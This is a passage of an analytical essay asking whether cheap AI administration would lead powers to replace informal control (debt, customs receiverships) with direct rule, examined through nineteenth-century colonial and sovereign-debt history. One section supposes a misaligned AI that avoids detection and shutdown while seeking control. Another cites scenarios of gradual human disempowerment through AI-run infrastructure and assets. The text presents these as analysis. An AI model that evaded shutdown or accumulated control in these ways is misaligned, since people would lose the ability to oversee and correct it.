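# Would cheap AI administration and enforcement make direct rule replace informal control?

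## What is the difference between informal control and direct rule, and why would AI matter to it?

Informal control is power over a state's decisions through debt, trade, treaties or threats, without a claim to sovereignty over that state. Under direct rule, the controlling power governs a territory in its own name, with its own officials and forces. Britain, France and other strong states used both during the nineteenth century. They often preferred informal control, and one common explanation is that direct rule was expensive because it required clerks, tax collectors, police, garrisons and sometimes an army to put down a revolt. Artificial intelligence (AI) matters here because software that keeps records, watches people and makes routine decisions might do much of the same work for less, since its owner can copy it at little expense. If expense kept strong powers from governing weaker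 ones directly, cheap AI administration could remove that restraint.

### A scale of control

Forms of control differ by degree, and informal control is the loosest. *The Imperialism of Free Trade* (Gallagher and Robinson, 1953) gives an early example from Brazil. The British navy carried the Portuguese royal family there after Portugal's breach with Napoleon, and in 1810 the British representative extracted a trade treaty under which British goods paid a lower tariff than goods from Portugal itself. Britain had no governor in Rio de Janeiro, but the Portuguese court set the tariffs Britain wanted.

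Financial control is a tighter form of informal control. Foreign creditors or their agents manage a debtor state's revenues, for instance by running its customs houses and paying bondholders out of the receipts. In the late 1870s Britain and France jointly supervised Egypt's finances to protect holders of Egyptian bonds, while Egypt still had its own ruler, the Khedive. In 1879 their pressure brought down the Khedive Ismail, and his son Tewfik replaced him, but neither power claimed sovereignty over the country.

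Under indirect rule, the controlling power claims sovereignty but exercises it through local rulers who keep part of their authority. Britain governed much of Africa this way, working through existing rulers where it found centralised states. In south-eastern Nigeria, where it found none, it appointed "warrant chiefs". Their power came mainly from the colonial decree that made them chiefs, according to the African Economic History Network's *Continuity or Change?*.

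Direct rule is at the opposite end of the range from informal control. In the parts of India that Britain administered itself, the colonial government levied taxes, ran monopolies in opium and salt, adjusted tariffs to help British exporters and guaranteed the returns of British railway investors, all without having to persuade an Indian government.

In *Blood and robots*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019) distinguishes coercion from conquest. A mugger who demands a wallet is using coercion, even if he hurts his victim, because the victim still decides whether to hand it over. If the mugger knocks him unconscious and goes through his pockets, that is conquest. Informal control resembles coercion because it works only as long as somebody on the other side complies.

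That person is usually a collaborator, meaning a member of the controlled society who supplies a foreign power with obedience, information, revenue or legitimacy in return for some benefit. The warrant chiefs were collaborators in this sense. The Argentine and Brazilian merchants and landowners whom Gallagher and Robinson describe were too, because they lived by foreign trade and worked in local politics to preserve the conditions for it. Direct rule also needs collaborators, though the foreign power can fill more posts with its own officials.

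The scale combines legal title, or who claims sovereignty, with delegation, or who does the governing, and the two can vary separately. *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011) concentrates on delegation and places empires, spheres of influence and national governments on a single continuum, according to how much authority the stronger unit leaves to the weaker one. Its main hypothesis is that a weaker unit with its own centralised government will tend to get indirect rule, because the stronger unit can rule through that government. The Nigerian pattern fits this hypothesis. Egypt shows that title and delegation can differ. British troops occupied the country in 1882 and left the Khedive in place, yet Gladstone, the prime minister, concluded that "we are an Egyptian government". AI is most clearly relevant to delegation, since it might take over work that a ruler now leaves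 to other people. Legal title depends on law and on recognition by other states, and cheaper administration does not obviously change either.

### Where the term "informal empire" comes from

Historians usually call informal control "informal empire". Attard (2022), in *Informal Empire*, traces the term to Charles Fay, a Cambridge economic historian who coined it in lectures at Oxford in 1933. Britain had just given up free trade and restored preferences for goods from its colonies and dominions. That left Argentina in an awkward position, because it was legally outside the empire but had built its economy on British capital and British customers. Fay described Britain's policy choice as one between Canada and Argentina, "formal empire or informal empire". He used the term for an economic relationship and did not think Britain controlled Argentina politically.

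Gallagher and Robinson established the standard modern meaning of "informal empire". They argued that historians who studied only the colonies were judging an iceberg by the part above the water. By their figures, Britain had accumulated £1,187 million in credit abroad by 1880, no more than a sixth of it in the formal empire. They held that trade and political pressure had worked together in the rest of the world, and that formal and informal empire differed only in degree. In their account, India passed from informal to formal empire and back again after the Second World War. They also argued that Britain annexed territory mainly when informal methods failed to provide security.

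Not everyone accepted the wider meaning. Harry Ferns, a historian of Anglo-Argentine relations whom Attard discusses, replied that if imperialism means control through political power, the verdict on Britain in Argentina must be "Not Guilty". Argentine leaders had welcomed British money for reasons of their own. The objection has some force, and it supports a narrow definition. Informal control exists where the stronger party can change what the weaker government decides, so a country that trades heavily with a stronger partner because its leaders want to is not under informal control. A wider definition would count every large trading partner as a power that "stopped short" of conquest, and would lead us to ask what restrained governments that had never wanted control.

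### The argument

The case for expecting AI to replace informal control with direct rule has three premises.

1. Powers that controlled weaker states stopped at informal control because direct rule cost too much.
2. AI sharply lowers the cost of direct rule.
3. Nothing else restrained those powers, and nothing else would restrain a ruler equipped with AI.

If all three hold, informal restraint disappears, and whoever can govern directly will do so.

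The first premise is historical, and evidence for it has to come from budgets, garrisons and the reasoning of ministers and creditors. Contemporaries sometimes talked this way. In 1846 the liberal politician Edward Buller told Parliament that under free trade foreign nations would become valuable colonies "without imposing on us the responsibility of governing them". But responsibility covers more than expense. Attard, summarizing Gallagher and Robinson, likewise says that British governments avoided the expense, inconvenience and complications of formal rule, and of these only expense is plainly a matter of money.

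The second premise is technical. The cost of rule here means what the controlling power spends on administration, surveillance, garrisons and putting down revolt.

For surveillance, one of the four items, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic reduction in the cost and labour of watching people at scale. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian grant that AI can make repression cheaper, faster and more precise in the short run, but argue that a binding constraint limits a regime's ability to predict and pre-empt opposition across a whole society.

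Savings on local helpers matter as much as savings on clerks. A ruler who works through a chief has a principal-agent problem: the chief (the agent) may have different interests and information from the ruler (the principal). The chief knows who can pay tax and may not tell the ruler. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* studies this problem among armed groups and village chiefs in eastern Congo. The more power a chief had over the villagers relative to the armed group, the more the group ruled through him. Over time the group collected more of the taxes itself and took over the administration of justice. Direct rule replaced indirect rule once the group could do the chief's work. AI might speed up such a change by supplying the information that outsiders lack. But the armed groups also needed legitimacy, which they gained through the chiefs' efforts on their behalf, and it is harder to picture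 AI providing that.

The third premise concerns motives. Suppose a government declined to annex a debtor state both because a garrison was expensive and because a rival power would have gone to war over it. Expense was then a real reason for restraint, but removing it would not have changed the decision. War with rivals, opposition at home and resistance provoked by conquest are residual costs, meaning costs that cheaper labour does not reduce. The premise also assumes that direct rule is worth having. Its yield, meaning the money, resources, security or obedience the ruler gets from it, has to compare well with the yield of informal control, whatever the two cost.

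This three-step version is a reconstruction that combines claims historians, political scientists and AI researchers mostly make separately. Gartzke comes close to making the whole argument about states in his lecture slides *Democracy and Robots* (2020). He argues that military automation can reduce the costs of occupation as well as casualties, and that a "second colonial era" may follow. In his account, a state can make, buy or take what it wants, and it prefers to take when taking is cheap. He suggests that some places may become cheap enough to govern that powerful states will take what they now get through trade.

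The slides' argument is deduced from a simple model without data, and Gartzke's own work contains reasons for caution. In *Blood and robots* he attributes the modern turn from conquest to commerce to changes in the value of occupation as well as its cost. He writes that ancient Rome with modern weapons might have conquered all of Eurasia, but a Rome with the industry to build those weapons would have found trade more attractive. He also expects the weaker side in an automated war to attack the stronger side's civilians because it can no longer hurt that side's soldiers, so automation would increase this harm to the stronger side.

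### Three possible rulers

The "ruler" in the third premise could be any of several very different actors. The most familiar is a state, which has a treasury, armed forces, foreign rivals, and a public, or at least an elite, at home that can object. The historical record is mostly about states, so it is most informative about this case.

The controlling party could also be a small group that commands AI, such as the heads of a company or a circle of officers or politicians. Such groups have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Gartzke argues that automation weakens this check, because a government that no longer depends on its people as workers and soldiers can suppress them with AI surveillance and robotic police. The group may then seek to control its own country. Informal control would mean steering the government through money, contracts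 and services it cannot do without, and direct rule would mean replacing that government.

The last candidate is a misaligned AI, a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It may still be very capable, and it may follow instructions for as long as doing so serves its own goals.

A misaligned AI would have no taxpayers or voters. It would still need electricity, chips and maintenance, but it might care less about expense than about the risk that people would detect it and shut it down. Evidence about Victorian cabinets is therefore a poor guide to what it would do. A state that replaces local chiefs with AI still has a principal-agent problem, because the AI may also be misaligned. A misaligned AI that governed through copies of itself would escape that problem only if the copies shared its goals.

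### Why anyone compares AI power to finance

Several works on AI risk describe humans losing control without any open seizure of power. This looks a good deal like informal control, such as a customs receivership.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how competition can make AI hard to remove. Firms and armies hand decisions to AI because it is faster, and competitors have to follow. Once AI-managed operations set the pace, keeping up takes still more AI. Eventually nobody can separate essential infrastructure and markets from the systems that run them without risking collapse, even though each decision along the way looks sensible and saves time or money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an organisation may keep its legal authority, and even physical access to the machines, but struggle to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Egypt under financial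 control was in a similar position, with a Khedive holding the title while others managed the revenue. The 2026 paper does not treat this outcome as inevitable, because fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the job and rehearsed procedures for switching over all make it easier to turn an AI system off.

Ownership is another possible route to control. In the milder scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), people stay rich in absolute terms, through shares or government payments, while AI systems control a growing part of the world's resources and make more of its economic decisions. This is a projection, and it does not require any single AI to intend the result.

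*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers "A-corps", asset-holding corporations that AI agents would run. In response to the worry that A-corps might hasten human disempowerment, it argues that governments could tax their assets and redistribute them, and that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. If the AI's private goal diverged from that of the company's human owner, the owner could take the assets out as dividends and wind the company up. A nineteenth-century bondholder could sometimes call on a government with a navy when a debtor stopped paying, but an AI that held its wealth through an A-corp would depend on the courts and legislatures of the people it hoped to influence.

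## What did direct rule cost, and what did control through debt cost?

France spent 1.31 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) on its colonial empire between 1833 and 1962, according to *Colonialism on the Cheap* (Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues, 2024), which bases the figure on ministry accounts, colonial budgets and loan records. The armed forces took 82 per cent of this spending. Subsidies to the colonies' civil governments took 13 per cent, or 16 per cent if we include loans that the colonies probably never repaid. The colonial ministry and similar bodies in Paris took about 1 per cent.

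French taxpayers therefore paid mainly for soldiers. The clerks and tax collectors, whose work looks easiest to automate, hardly appear in these accounts because the colonies paid them out of their own taxes. So the claim that direct rule cost too much can mean either that it cost too much for the treasury in Paris or London, or that it cost more than the people under colonial rule could support.

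### Officials, and the taxpayers who supported them

A French law of April 1900 made the colonies financially autonomous. *The Black Man's Burden* (Huillery 2009) describes how this worked in French West Africa, a federation of eight colonies. The French national budget paid for conquest, pacification and the ministry in Paris. The federation and its colonies paid for almost everything else, including the salaries of French administrators, teachers and doctors. The federation raised its money mainly from trade taxes, and the individual colonies raised theirs mainly from direct taxes.

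French West Africa cost France very little. Huillery's journal article *The Black Man's Burden* (2014) puts the cost at 0.29 per cent of French public spending, of which 0.24 points went on the military and central administration and 0.05 on developing the region. France supplied about 2 per cent of the federation's revenue. Huillery's earlier working paper gives a far lower cost, 0.007 per cent, mainly because it leaves out military spending and the Paris ministry. It also subtracts the subsidies that West Africa paid to France.

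The same officials were very expensive for the colony. In 1910 a first-rank French administrator earned 14,000 francs a year plus a 4,000-franc allowance for serving abroad, while an African taxpayer paid a poll tax of 3 francs. By Huillery's arithmetic, it took 6,000 taxpayers to support one administrator. A French teacher cost 6,000 francs before the allowance, and an African instructor cost 600. Eight governors with their cabinets and about 120 district administrators took more than 13 per cent of local public spending, according to a passage from the 2014 article reproduced in *Africans Covered 98% of the Cost of Administering Colonial French West Africa*. The working paper's figure is 20 per cent on average, but it also covers the federal government and the officials' material expenses.

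Colonial governments responded by employing very few Europeans. French West Africa had 120 district administrators for a population of almost 12 million in 1910, or about one for every 100,000 people. *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'* (Richens, 2009) counts barely 3,000 European administrators in the British, French and Belgian colonies of sub-Saharan Africa in the late 1930s, for nearly 90 million people. The Indian Civil Service had roughly a thousand senior officials for some 300 million people around 1900.

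These ratios count only the foreign officials at the top and leave out the local clerks, interpreters, constables and chiefs who did most of the governing. In French West Africa, for instance, Africans made up almost 90 per cent of education and health staff after 1930. The ratios show how few foreigners a colony could afford, but not how much labour it took to govern one.

Britain had a similar rule that colonies should pay for themselves, and Darwin's *Widening The Gap* says exceptions were "rare and brief" between 1830 and 1880. A colony with little foreign trade to tax had to raise its revenue from farmers. If they produced no surplus, or there was no system for collecting it, a colonial state could exist only if the home government paid for it. India had such a system. In 1860–61 land revenue supplied 43 per cent of its public income and the opium monopoly 17 per cent. The money went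 largely to a huge army. From 1834 to 1848 the East India Company's government had revenues of about £20 million a year but spent only £1.4 million in total on transport and other improvements.

Where the rule held, the barrier to direct rule was often a lack of local revenue. A territory could be cheap to conquer but too poor to pay the officials needed to run it. Colonial powers got round this by providing very little government. French West Africa had one teacher for every 42,500 people in 1910. Its inhabitants also owed days of unpaid labour on public works, which budgets did not record as a cost. A machine that did an administrator's work at the cost of an African clerk's wage would have made far more difference to the federation's budget than to France's.

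### Information

Colonial rulers spent a good deal of effort getting information, but their accounts have no line for it. Richens quotes a 1935 Sierra Leone report on how officials were to reorganise a people's government. They had to trace the people's history, find out what remained of their institutions and propose something they would accept and obey. There was one administrator for tens of thousands of people, so officials had to get most of this knowledge from chiefs and elders, who had an interest in the answer. Land rights and chiefs' offices depended on what counted as custom, so rival claimants gave different versions of it. One official in Ghana complained that the manufacture of new traditions had reached "the status of a rural industry".

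What governments didn't know about people's earnings also affected what they could tax. The poll tax, which charged everyone the same whatever they earned, supplied 39 per cent of the local budgets' revenue in French West Africa between 1907 and 1957. The colonies introduced an income tax in 1933, but in 1956 it still brought in only a quarter of their personal tax revenue. Poverty and politics may explain part of this, but an income tax also requires the collector to know what each person earns. Chiefs could much more easily supply a head count, which is all a poll tax requires.

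Part of the cost of poor information was thus revenue that the government never collected, and I know of no reliable estimate of how much it lost. Better surveillance through AI could therefore raise the revenue from direct rule as well as lower its cost.

### Garrisons and revolt

For most of its history the French empire was cheap to hold. Cogneau and colleagues put its total cost at 0.36 per cent of French GDP in 1833–69, 0.52 per cent in 1870–1919 and 0.62 per cent in 1920–39. Military spending on the empire did not exceed 1 per cent of GDP in any year before the Second World War. During the independence wars in Indochina and Algeria, in 1946–62, the empire cost 3.18 per cent of GDP, of which 2.55 points was military spending. At the height of the fighting, the empire took up to 16 per cent of central government spending.

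The cost of direct rule varied widely across the French empire. Indochina had 40 per cent of the empire's population in 1925 but received almost no net civil subsidy from France over the whole period, and for much of that time it paid more into the French budget than it got back. France's main costs there came from conquering the colony and, especially, from losing it. Algeria, with a tenth of the empire's people, accounted for half of all French spending on the empire, largely because of its war of independence. War also drove up Portugal's military spending on its colonies, which reached 3.5 per cent of GDP during the wars of 1960–74.

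The cost of suppressing revolts was therefore irregular and hard to predict. A government could hold a colony for decades with a modest garrison and then face a bill larger than everything it had spent before. This pattern doesn't show up in an average over 130 years or in the budget from a quiet year. A minister deciding whether to annex a territory would have had to guess the chance of a war that might come long after he left office.

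Some revolts came early. In *The Cost to the United States of War*, the American writer Atkinson attributed more than $600 million in costs to the war in the Philippines. He admitted that he had no exact data for dividing up the accounts, and he wrote to condemn the war, so his figure is best read as an opponent's estimate. Darwin notes that Britain's frontier wars in New Zealand and the Eastern Cape took thousands of troops and cost millions of pounds.

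Rulers kept garrisons cheap by recruiting locally. After 1912 about four-fifths of the colonial soldiers in the French army were conscripts, and many of them fought in other colonies. India paid for its own defence, which its British rulers defined very broadly. Chiefs also helped protect colonial governments. Under indirect rule people fought over who should be chief, and these quarrels were easier to contain than a rising against the government. Richens cites an official in Ghana who described the disturbances there in 1930 as "faction fights". A ruler who replaced chiefs with machines would save the chiefs' salaries but might lose this protection.

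Cogneau and colleagues have no military data for 1940–45, and they relied on secondary sources and approximations for the two independence wars. Their paper has not gone through peer review. They count only money, mainly what passed between France and its colonies. They leave out the taxes and forced service that France imposed on colonised people, and the land that settlers took.

### The argument over British defence

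Estimates for Britain conflict more sharply. The economic historians Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback argued in a 1986 book that British taxpayers carried an unusually heavy military burden for the empire. Balachandran (1990) sets out their figures in *Imperialism*. Defence cost each resident of Britain just over £1 a year before the First World War. If Britain had had no empire and had spent at French and German levels, each resident would have saved £0.63. Adding subsidies brought the cost of the empire to £0.71 a head. Including the effect of cheap colonial borrowing on British interest rates raised it to £0.95, together with the services of the Crown Agents, who bought goods and placed loans for colonial governments.

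In *The British Empire, 1870-1914*, Offer (1993) replied that British defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany. Much of the disagreement is about how to divide a shared cost. The navy that guarded the route to India also guarded Britain's food imports. The empire was responsible for most of the cost of those ships if Britain built them because of India, but for only a small part if Britain would have built them anyway. Balachandran similarly points out that settling the matter would require knowing what Europe would have looked like without the British empire, and nobody knows that.

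I think Offer's side has the stronger argument, at least on the cost of ruling. A battle fleet mainly protects against other great powers, so it is a residual cost, one that AI administration would leave in place. Even if Davis and Huttenback were right about the total, they were mostly measuring that cost.

Their work is more useful on who paid. They traced the shareholders of 260 companies and compared them with the people who paid British taxes. The upper classes, particularly around London, were keen investors in the empire and received more in imperial subsidies than they paid in tax, while the middle classes paid more than they received. The total for the whole country is a weak guide to what its government would choose, because an empire could be a poor bargain for the country but still benefit the people with most influence over policy.

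### The Ottoman Public Debt Administration

Creditors secured revenues from the Ottoman Empire without governing it. The empire had borrowed heavily in Europe since the 1850s and defaulted in 1875–76. In December 1881 the sultan's government settled with its bondholders through the Decree of Muharrem, which cut the debt by nearly half. In return, the government handed several revenues to a new body, the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, until the remaining debt was paid off. These were chiefly the salt and tobacco monopolies, the stamp duty and the taxes on spirits, fish and silk.

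A council of seven ran the administration. Five members represented foreign bondholders (British and Dutch, French, German, Austro-Hungarian and Italian), one represented Ottoman bondholders, and one the local bankers who held a privileged class of debt. The council had its own offices in the provinces, which sold salt and stamps and collected the assigned taxes. It took its running costs out of the receipts and paid the bondholders from what was left. Ottoman taxpayers therefore funded the debt collection, at almost no cost to European treasuries.

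From 1884 the council leased the tobacco monopoly to the Régie, a company owned by European banks, for a fixed rent and a share of profits. Growers could legally sell only to the Régie or for export, and many smuggled their crop instead. The company hired its own armed guards to fight the smugglers, and many people died. Control through debt therefore still required some force, which the creditors left to a contractor.

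The administration also needed many officials. Shortly before the First World War it employed around 9,000 people, more than the Ottoman finance ministry, and handled roughly a quarter to a third of state revenue. Most of these employees were Ottoman subjects on local pay, with Europeans in the senior posts. The total is three times the number of European administrators in Richens's African count, although that count includes only senior foreigners and so isn't directly comparable. Still, the size of the workforce undermines the idea that creditors chose financial control to save on clerks.

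Control through debt spared the Ottoman Empire's creditors the expense of maintaining an army and a working state. The Ottoman state still supplied the soldiers, gendarmes and courts that made people obey, and it bore the risk of revolt. But the creditors gained only narrow control in exchange. They could collect the salt tax, but the sultan's government still chose its alliances and fought its own wars, including several that hurt its finances.

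With AI, the council could have used the same software as a colonial governor to catch smugglers and check receipts. Automating clerical work would have made both forms of control cheaper. It would have favoured direct rule only if it saved more money there, and the largest difference between the two was in the cost of soldiers.

### The Dominican Republic under both forms

The United States tried financial control and then direct rule in the Dominican Republic within twelve years. By 1904 the country owed its creditors more than $30 million and could not pay, and European governments were pressing their citizens' claims. From April 1905 an American receiver took charge of the customs houses under a temporary agreement. He passed 45 per cent of the receipts to the Dominican government and set aside 55 per cent for creditors. A 1907 convention extended the arrangement until the country had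 repaid a new $20 million loan, which it used to buy out the old claims at a discount.

A few Americans ran the receivership, supervising a mostly Dominican customs service, and customs revenue covered their pay. Receipts rose from a little under $2 million in 1904 to more than $3 million within a few years. President Theodore Roosevelt claimed that the Dominican government was getting more from its 45 per cent share of the receipts than it had previously got from all of them. American warships also patrolled the coast and discouraged rebels from seizing the ports. The US Navy paid for that, so the receivership's own accounts understate its cost.

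The receiver controlled the revenue collected at the ports, but he had no say over how the government spent its share. To make up for this, the 1907 convention forbade any increase in the public debt without American consent. This worked while President Ramón Cáceres kept order. After his murder in 1911, a series of weak governments fought rebels, left salaries and suppliers unpaid, and borrowed to keep going. Washington treated the arrears as new debt and therefore as a breach of the convention. In 1915 it demanded an American financial adviser with power over spending and a constabulary under American command, and President Juan Isidro Jiménez refused.

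When Jiménez's war minister rebelled in the spring of 1916, US marines landed and Jiménez resigned. The Dominican congress chose Francisco Henríquez y Carvajal to replace him. The United States then withheld the customs money, the strongest measure its financial control allowed, and public employees went without pay for months. Henríquez still refused the American terms. On 29 November 1916 Captain Harry Knapp of the US Navy proclaimed a military government, citing the debt clause.

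Coercion had failed because the other side refused to comply, even when it had no money. American officials were also worried about German influence in the Caribbean during the war. Nothing suggests that direct rule had become cheaper. Washington adopted it, though it was more expensive, because informal control had stopped producing the results it wanted. This fits Gallagher and Robinson's view of when Britain annexed territory.

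Under military government, American naval and marine officers ran the Dominican ministries, and the congress stopped sitting. Between 2,000 and 3,000 marines occupied a country of about 900,000 people, one marine for every 300 to 450 inhabitants. They disarmed the population, trained a new constabulary and fought guerrillas in the eastern sugar districts until 1922. Dominican revenue and new loans paid for the civil government, the constabulary, roads and schools, while the US military budget paid for the marines. France had split the costs the same way in West Africa.

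Revenue also limited the military government. High sugar prices filled the treasury until 1920. When prices collapsed, the officers closed schools, cut public works and borrowed. It is hard to say whether direct rule itself raised more money than the receivership had, because world prices affected customs receipts far more than any change in who ran the ministries.

The customs receivership continued throughout the occupation, with much the same staff and duties. Direct rule mainly added troops to the existing financial control. The United States withdrew the troops in 1924, after signing a new convention that kept the receiver in charge of the customs houses, and the receivership lasted until 1941.

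## Was cost the reason creditors and their governments stopped short of annexation?

Gallagher and Robinson thought British governments throughout the nineteenth century took over territory because informal control had stopped working, much as Washington did in the Dominican Republic. If that is right, removing the expense of direct rule would change less than is assumed in the argument about AI, because that expense usually didn't determine when informal control ended.

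### When informal control was enough

Gallagher and Robinson name six conditions that shaped Britain's political tie to a weaker territory:

1. the territory's economic value
2. the strength of its political structure
3. its rulers' readiness to cooperate with British commercial or strategic aims
4. its society's ability to go through economic change without outside control
5. whether politics at home and abroad allowed Britain to intervene
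6. how far European rivals gave Britain a free hand

The list does not include administrative expense, though it matters indirectly, because a territory with a working government and cooperative rulers needs fewer British officials and soldiers. But cheaper administration would not have helped a minister facing a hostile Parliament or a rival power's navy.

South Africa shows how little territory Britain sometimes needed. From 1852 to 1877, Britain left the two Boer republics in the interior independent. Its main aim in the region was to protect the sea routes to the East by keeping other powers from acquiring bases near them, and it could do that from the coast. It had annexed Natal in 1843, and in the 1860s it kept the Boers out of Delagoa Bay and St Lucia Bay, so the republics depended on British ports. Governing the interior would have added little to the security of the sea routes, even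 if administration had been free.

Expense did not stop Britain from annexing places it thought it needed. Gallagher and Robinson point out that between 1841 and 1851, supposedly a period of indifference to empire, Britain took Sind and the Punjab in India, Natal and the Gold Coast in Africa, and Hong Kong, Labuan and New Zealand further east. In 1865 a parliamentary committee argued for giving up all but one of the West African settlements, but those settlements were growing while it sat. Politicians' complaints about the burden of colonies are therefore weak evidence of what they would do.

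Gallagher and Robinson argued that Britain extended control "informally if possible and formally if necessary". This rule can fit almost any outcome, because any annexation can be taken to show that informal control had failed, and the lack of one that it was enough. The historian D. C. M. Platt went further and, as Attard relates, questioned whether mid-Victorian governments had pursued an imperialism of free trade at all. A fair test needs a case where informal control visibly broke down at a known date before the takeover.

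### What collaborators supplied, and what they got

Robinson developed the third condition, willing local rulers, into a separate theory in a 1972 essay, *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism*. He argued that a handful of European officials could manage the large and varied societies of Africa and Asia because local people did most of the managing. According to *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, these intermediaries knew the local politics, economy and revenue system, and negotiated compromises between the foreigners and their own society.

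The Nizam of Hyderabad, who ruled a formally independent state in southern India, cooperated with the British in the late eighteenth century on condition that they gave him troops to use against his Indian enemies. British envoys also had to follow his court's diplomatic customs. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughal and Bengal governments, offered his services to the British in the 1770s while describing how the East India Company's corrupt officials drained Bengal of its wealth.

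In Robinson's account, a collaborator had to keep two bargains. The foreigners had to give him enough money, trade or protection to make cooperation worthwhile, and he had to keep enough authority at home to deliver what they wanted. These could conflict, as when a ruler raised taxes to pay foreign bondholders and angered the landowners and soldiers he needed. Once he lost their obedience, the foreign power could either give up what he had supplied or send its own officials and troops to get it.

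Robinson used the same reasoning to explain the end of empire, arguing that colonial governments left when they ran out of collaborators. Since losing collaborators led Europeans to take over in the nineteenth century and to leave in the twentieth, the theory needs another factor to predict which will happen. The cost of rule is an obvious candidate. A government that has lost its collaborator has to compare the cost of replacing him with the value of what it would abandon. If AI could do his work cheaply, it would matter most when he stopped cooperating, and much less before then.

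The theory has other gaps. Bührer and colleagues object that Robinson concentrated on elites and on a simple division between colonizers and colonized. They add that when cooperation failed, the colonial state usually tried to enforce it with violence, and that documents recording local consent often concealed coercion. Moir (1996) argues in *Loyalty and collaborationist theory* that Robinson's approach cannot explain why Canadians stayed loyal to Britain as they became self-governing.

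Replacing intermediaries also weakened colonial rule in the long run. Bührer and colleagues argue that colonial states lost touch with their subjects by replacing chiefs with bureaucracies, and they count this among the main causes of decolonization. A cheaper bureaucracy would not necessarily have prevented it.

### Egypt, 1876–82

Egypt was a self-governing province of the Ottoman Empire. Its ruler, the Khedive Ismail, had borrowed heavily in London and Paris to build railways and canals and to fight wars. In 1875 he sold his shares in the Suez Canal Company to the British government for £4 million, but this delayed default by only a few months. In April 1876, with debts of about £90 million, he suspended payments.

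The creditors' first remedy was a public debt office, the Caisse de la Dette Publique, which Ismail set up in May. Its European commissioners received the revenues he had pledged to bondholders. The British government declined to nominate a commissioner because it did not want responsibility for private loans. In November the bondholders' negotiators, George Goschen and Edmond Joubert, persuaded Ismail to accept a British controller for revenue and a French one for spending. This began the Anglo-French "Dual Control".

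Debt payments took more than half of Egypt's revenue. The Nile flood of 1877 was low, and famine followed in Upper Egypt, but the government kept collecting taxes. In August 1878 Ismail accepted a cabinet with a British finance minister, Charles Rivers Wilson, and a French minister of public works. To save money, this cabinet put some 2,500 army officers on half pay. In February 1879 a crowd of officers attacked Wilson and the Egyptian prime minister in the street. Ismail dismissed the European ministers in April, and in June the sultan deposed him at the request of Britain and France.

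His son Tewfik gave the creditors less trouble, but he owed his throne to foreigners. Under a law of 1880 about half the revenue went to the debt. Army officers, landowners and members of the chamber of delegates began to organize against the arrangement. In September 1881 Colonel Ahmed Urabi brought troops to the palace, and Tewfik agreed to a new cabinet, an assembly and a larger army. When the assembly met, it claimed the right to vote on the part of the budget not pledged to creditors. The two European controllers opposed this.

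In January 1882 Britain and France sent a joint note promising to support Tewfik. The note made him look like their servant and strengthened Urabi, who became war minister the next month. British and French warships arrived off Alexandria in May. Riots there in June killed about fifty Europeans and a larger number of Egyptians. On 11 July the British ships bombarded the city's forts. The French parliament refused to pay for an expedition, while the British Parliament voted £2.3 million for one. A British army defeated Urabi at Tel el-Kebir on 13 September.

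Egypt became no cheaper to govern in these six years, but the Khedive lost the ability to give the creditors what they wanted. Egyptian taxpayers had funded the financial control, whereas the occupation began at British taxpayers' expense. The Khedive's failure was in large part the creditors' doing, because their demands for revenue had turned the army against him.

Urabi's side was running Egypt in the summer of 1882, and its leaders said they would honour the debt, so "collapse" is too strong a word for what happened to the Egyptian government. The Khedive's authority had collapsed, and the British government no longer trusted anyone else in Cairo to protect its interests.

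Gallagher and Robinson call the motives for the invasion confused and varied. Ministers wanted to secure the Suez Canal, protect the bondholders and stop France from controlling the route to India. Gladstone had a good deal of money in Egyptian bonds. Nearly all of his cabinet thought intervention necessary, though for different reasons. The government planned to restore a stable government under the Khedive and then withdraw the army. But the expedition had damaged the structure of Egyptian rule so badly that only British force could hold it together, so the army stayed.

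Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 but did not annex it. The country remained legally Ottoman until December 1914, when Britain was at war with the sultan and declared a protectorate. Throughout that time Britain kept a garrison and advisers in Egypt, and Egyptian revenue met much of the expense. Annexation would have added very little to the cost of rule, so the cost of administration does not explain why Britain held back. Annexation would, however, have caused a quarrel with France and the other powers, whose commissioners still sat in the debt office and whose citizens had treaty rights in Egypt.

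### What the creditors wanted

Bondholders lent money to earn interest, and most of them had no use for territory. Peru defaulted in the 1870s, and in 1890 its British creditors gave up their claims in return for guano, annual payments and a 66-year lease of the state railways. They took over some of the country's most valuable assets, but did not ask for or get any say over its courts, army or foreign policy.

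The cost of rule could not have restrained bondholders as the first premise supposes, because taxpayers would have paid for the garrison. Some holders of Egyptian bonds were happy to see an army go to Cairo at public expense. But bondholders had no army of their own, and the governments that did were reluctant to use them on bondholders' behalf. In 1848 the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, told British diplomats that Britain had every right to take up its citizens' claims against foreign governments, but that people who chased high returns abroad should generally bear the loss.

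When governments did help creditors, they could often get payment without governing the debtor country. *Supersanctions and Sovereign Debt Repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2005) studies how sanctions affected countries that defaulted under the gold standard, between 1870 and 1913. It covers gunboat diplomacy, foreign control of a debtor's finances, asset seizures by private creditors and trade sanctions. Mitchener and Weidenmier use "supersanction" to mean military pressure or political control in response to a default.

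Mitchener and Weidenmier report that after a supersanction, the chance of default on a country's new bonds fell by more than 60 per cent on average. The extra interest it had to pay fell by about eight percentage points, and the time countries spent in default fell by almost 100 per cent. In the 2010 version of the study, they also find that debtors ran their public finances with more discipline afterwards.

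Some of the improvement probably had other causes. Settlements often reduced the debt and also handed over revenues, as the Ottoman one did in 1881, and a smaller debt is easier to pay whoever collects the taxes. Creditor governments may also have intervened where they expected intervention to work. "Supersanction" covers actions ranging from a naval threat to years of foreign control over a treasury, so the averages do not compare financial control with annexation.

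Even allowing generously for all this, the results suggest that creditors had little more to gain from annexation. If a customs receiver already collected the interest in full, a governor could not collect more of it. The debtor's government could also gain from the arrangement. Mitchener and Weidenmier find that defaulters who gave up control of their finances for a long period could borrow large new sums. In Robinson's terms, this credit was the collaborator's reward, and it gave some governments a reason to put up with the receiver.

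States often wanted more than repayment. Britain cared about the Suez Canal, and the United States worried about German influence in the Caribbean. A government with wider aims than its bondholders might well have taken more control if doing so had been cheap and no rival had blocked it.

### Rival powers

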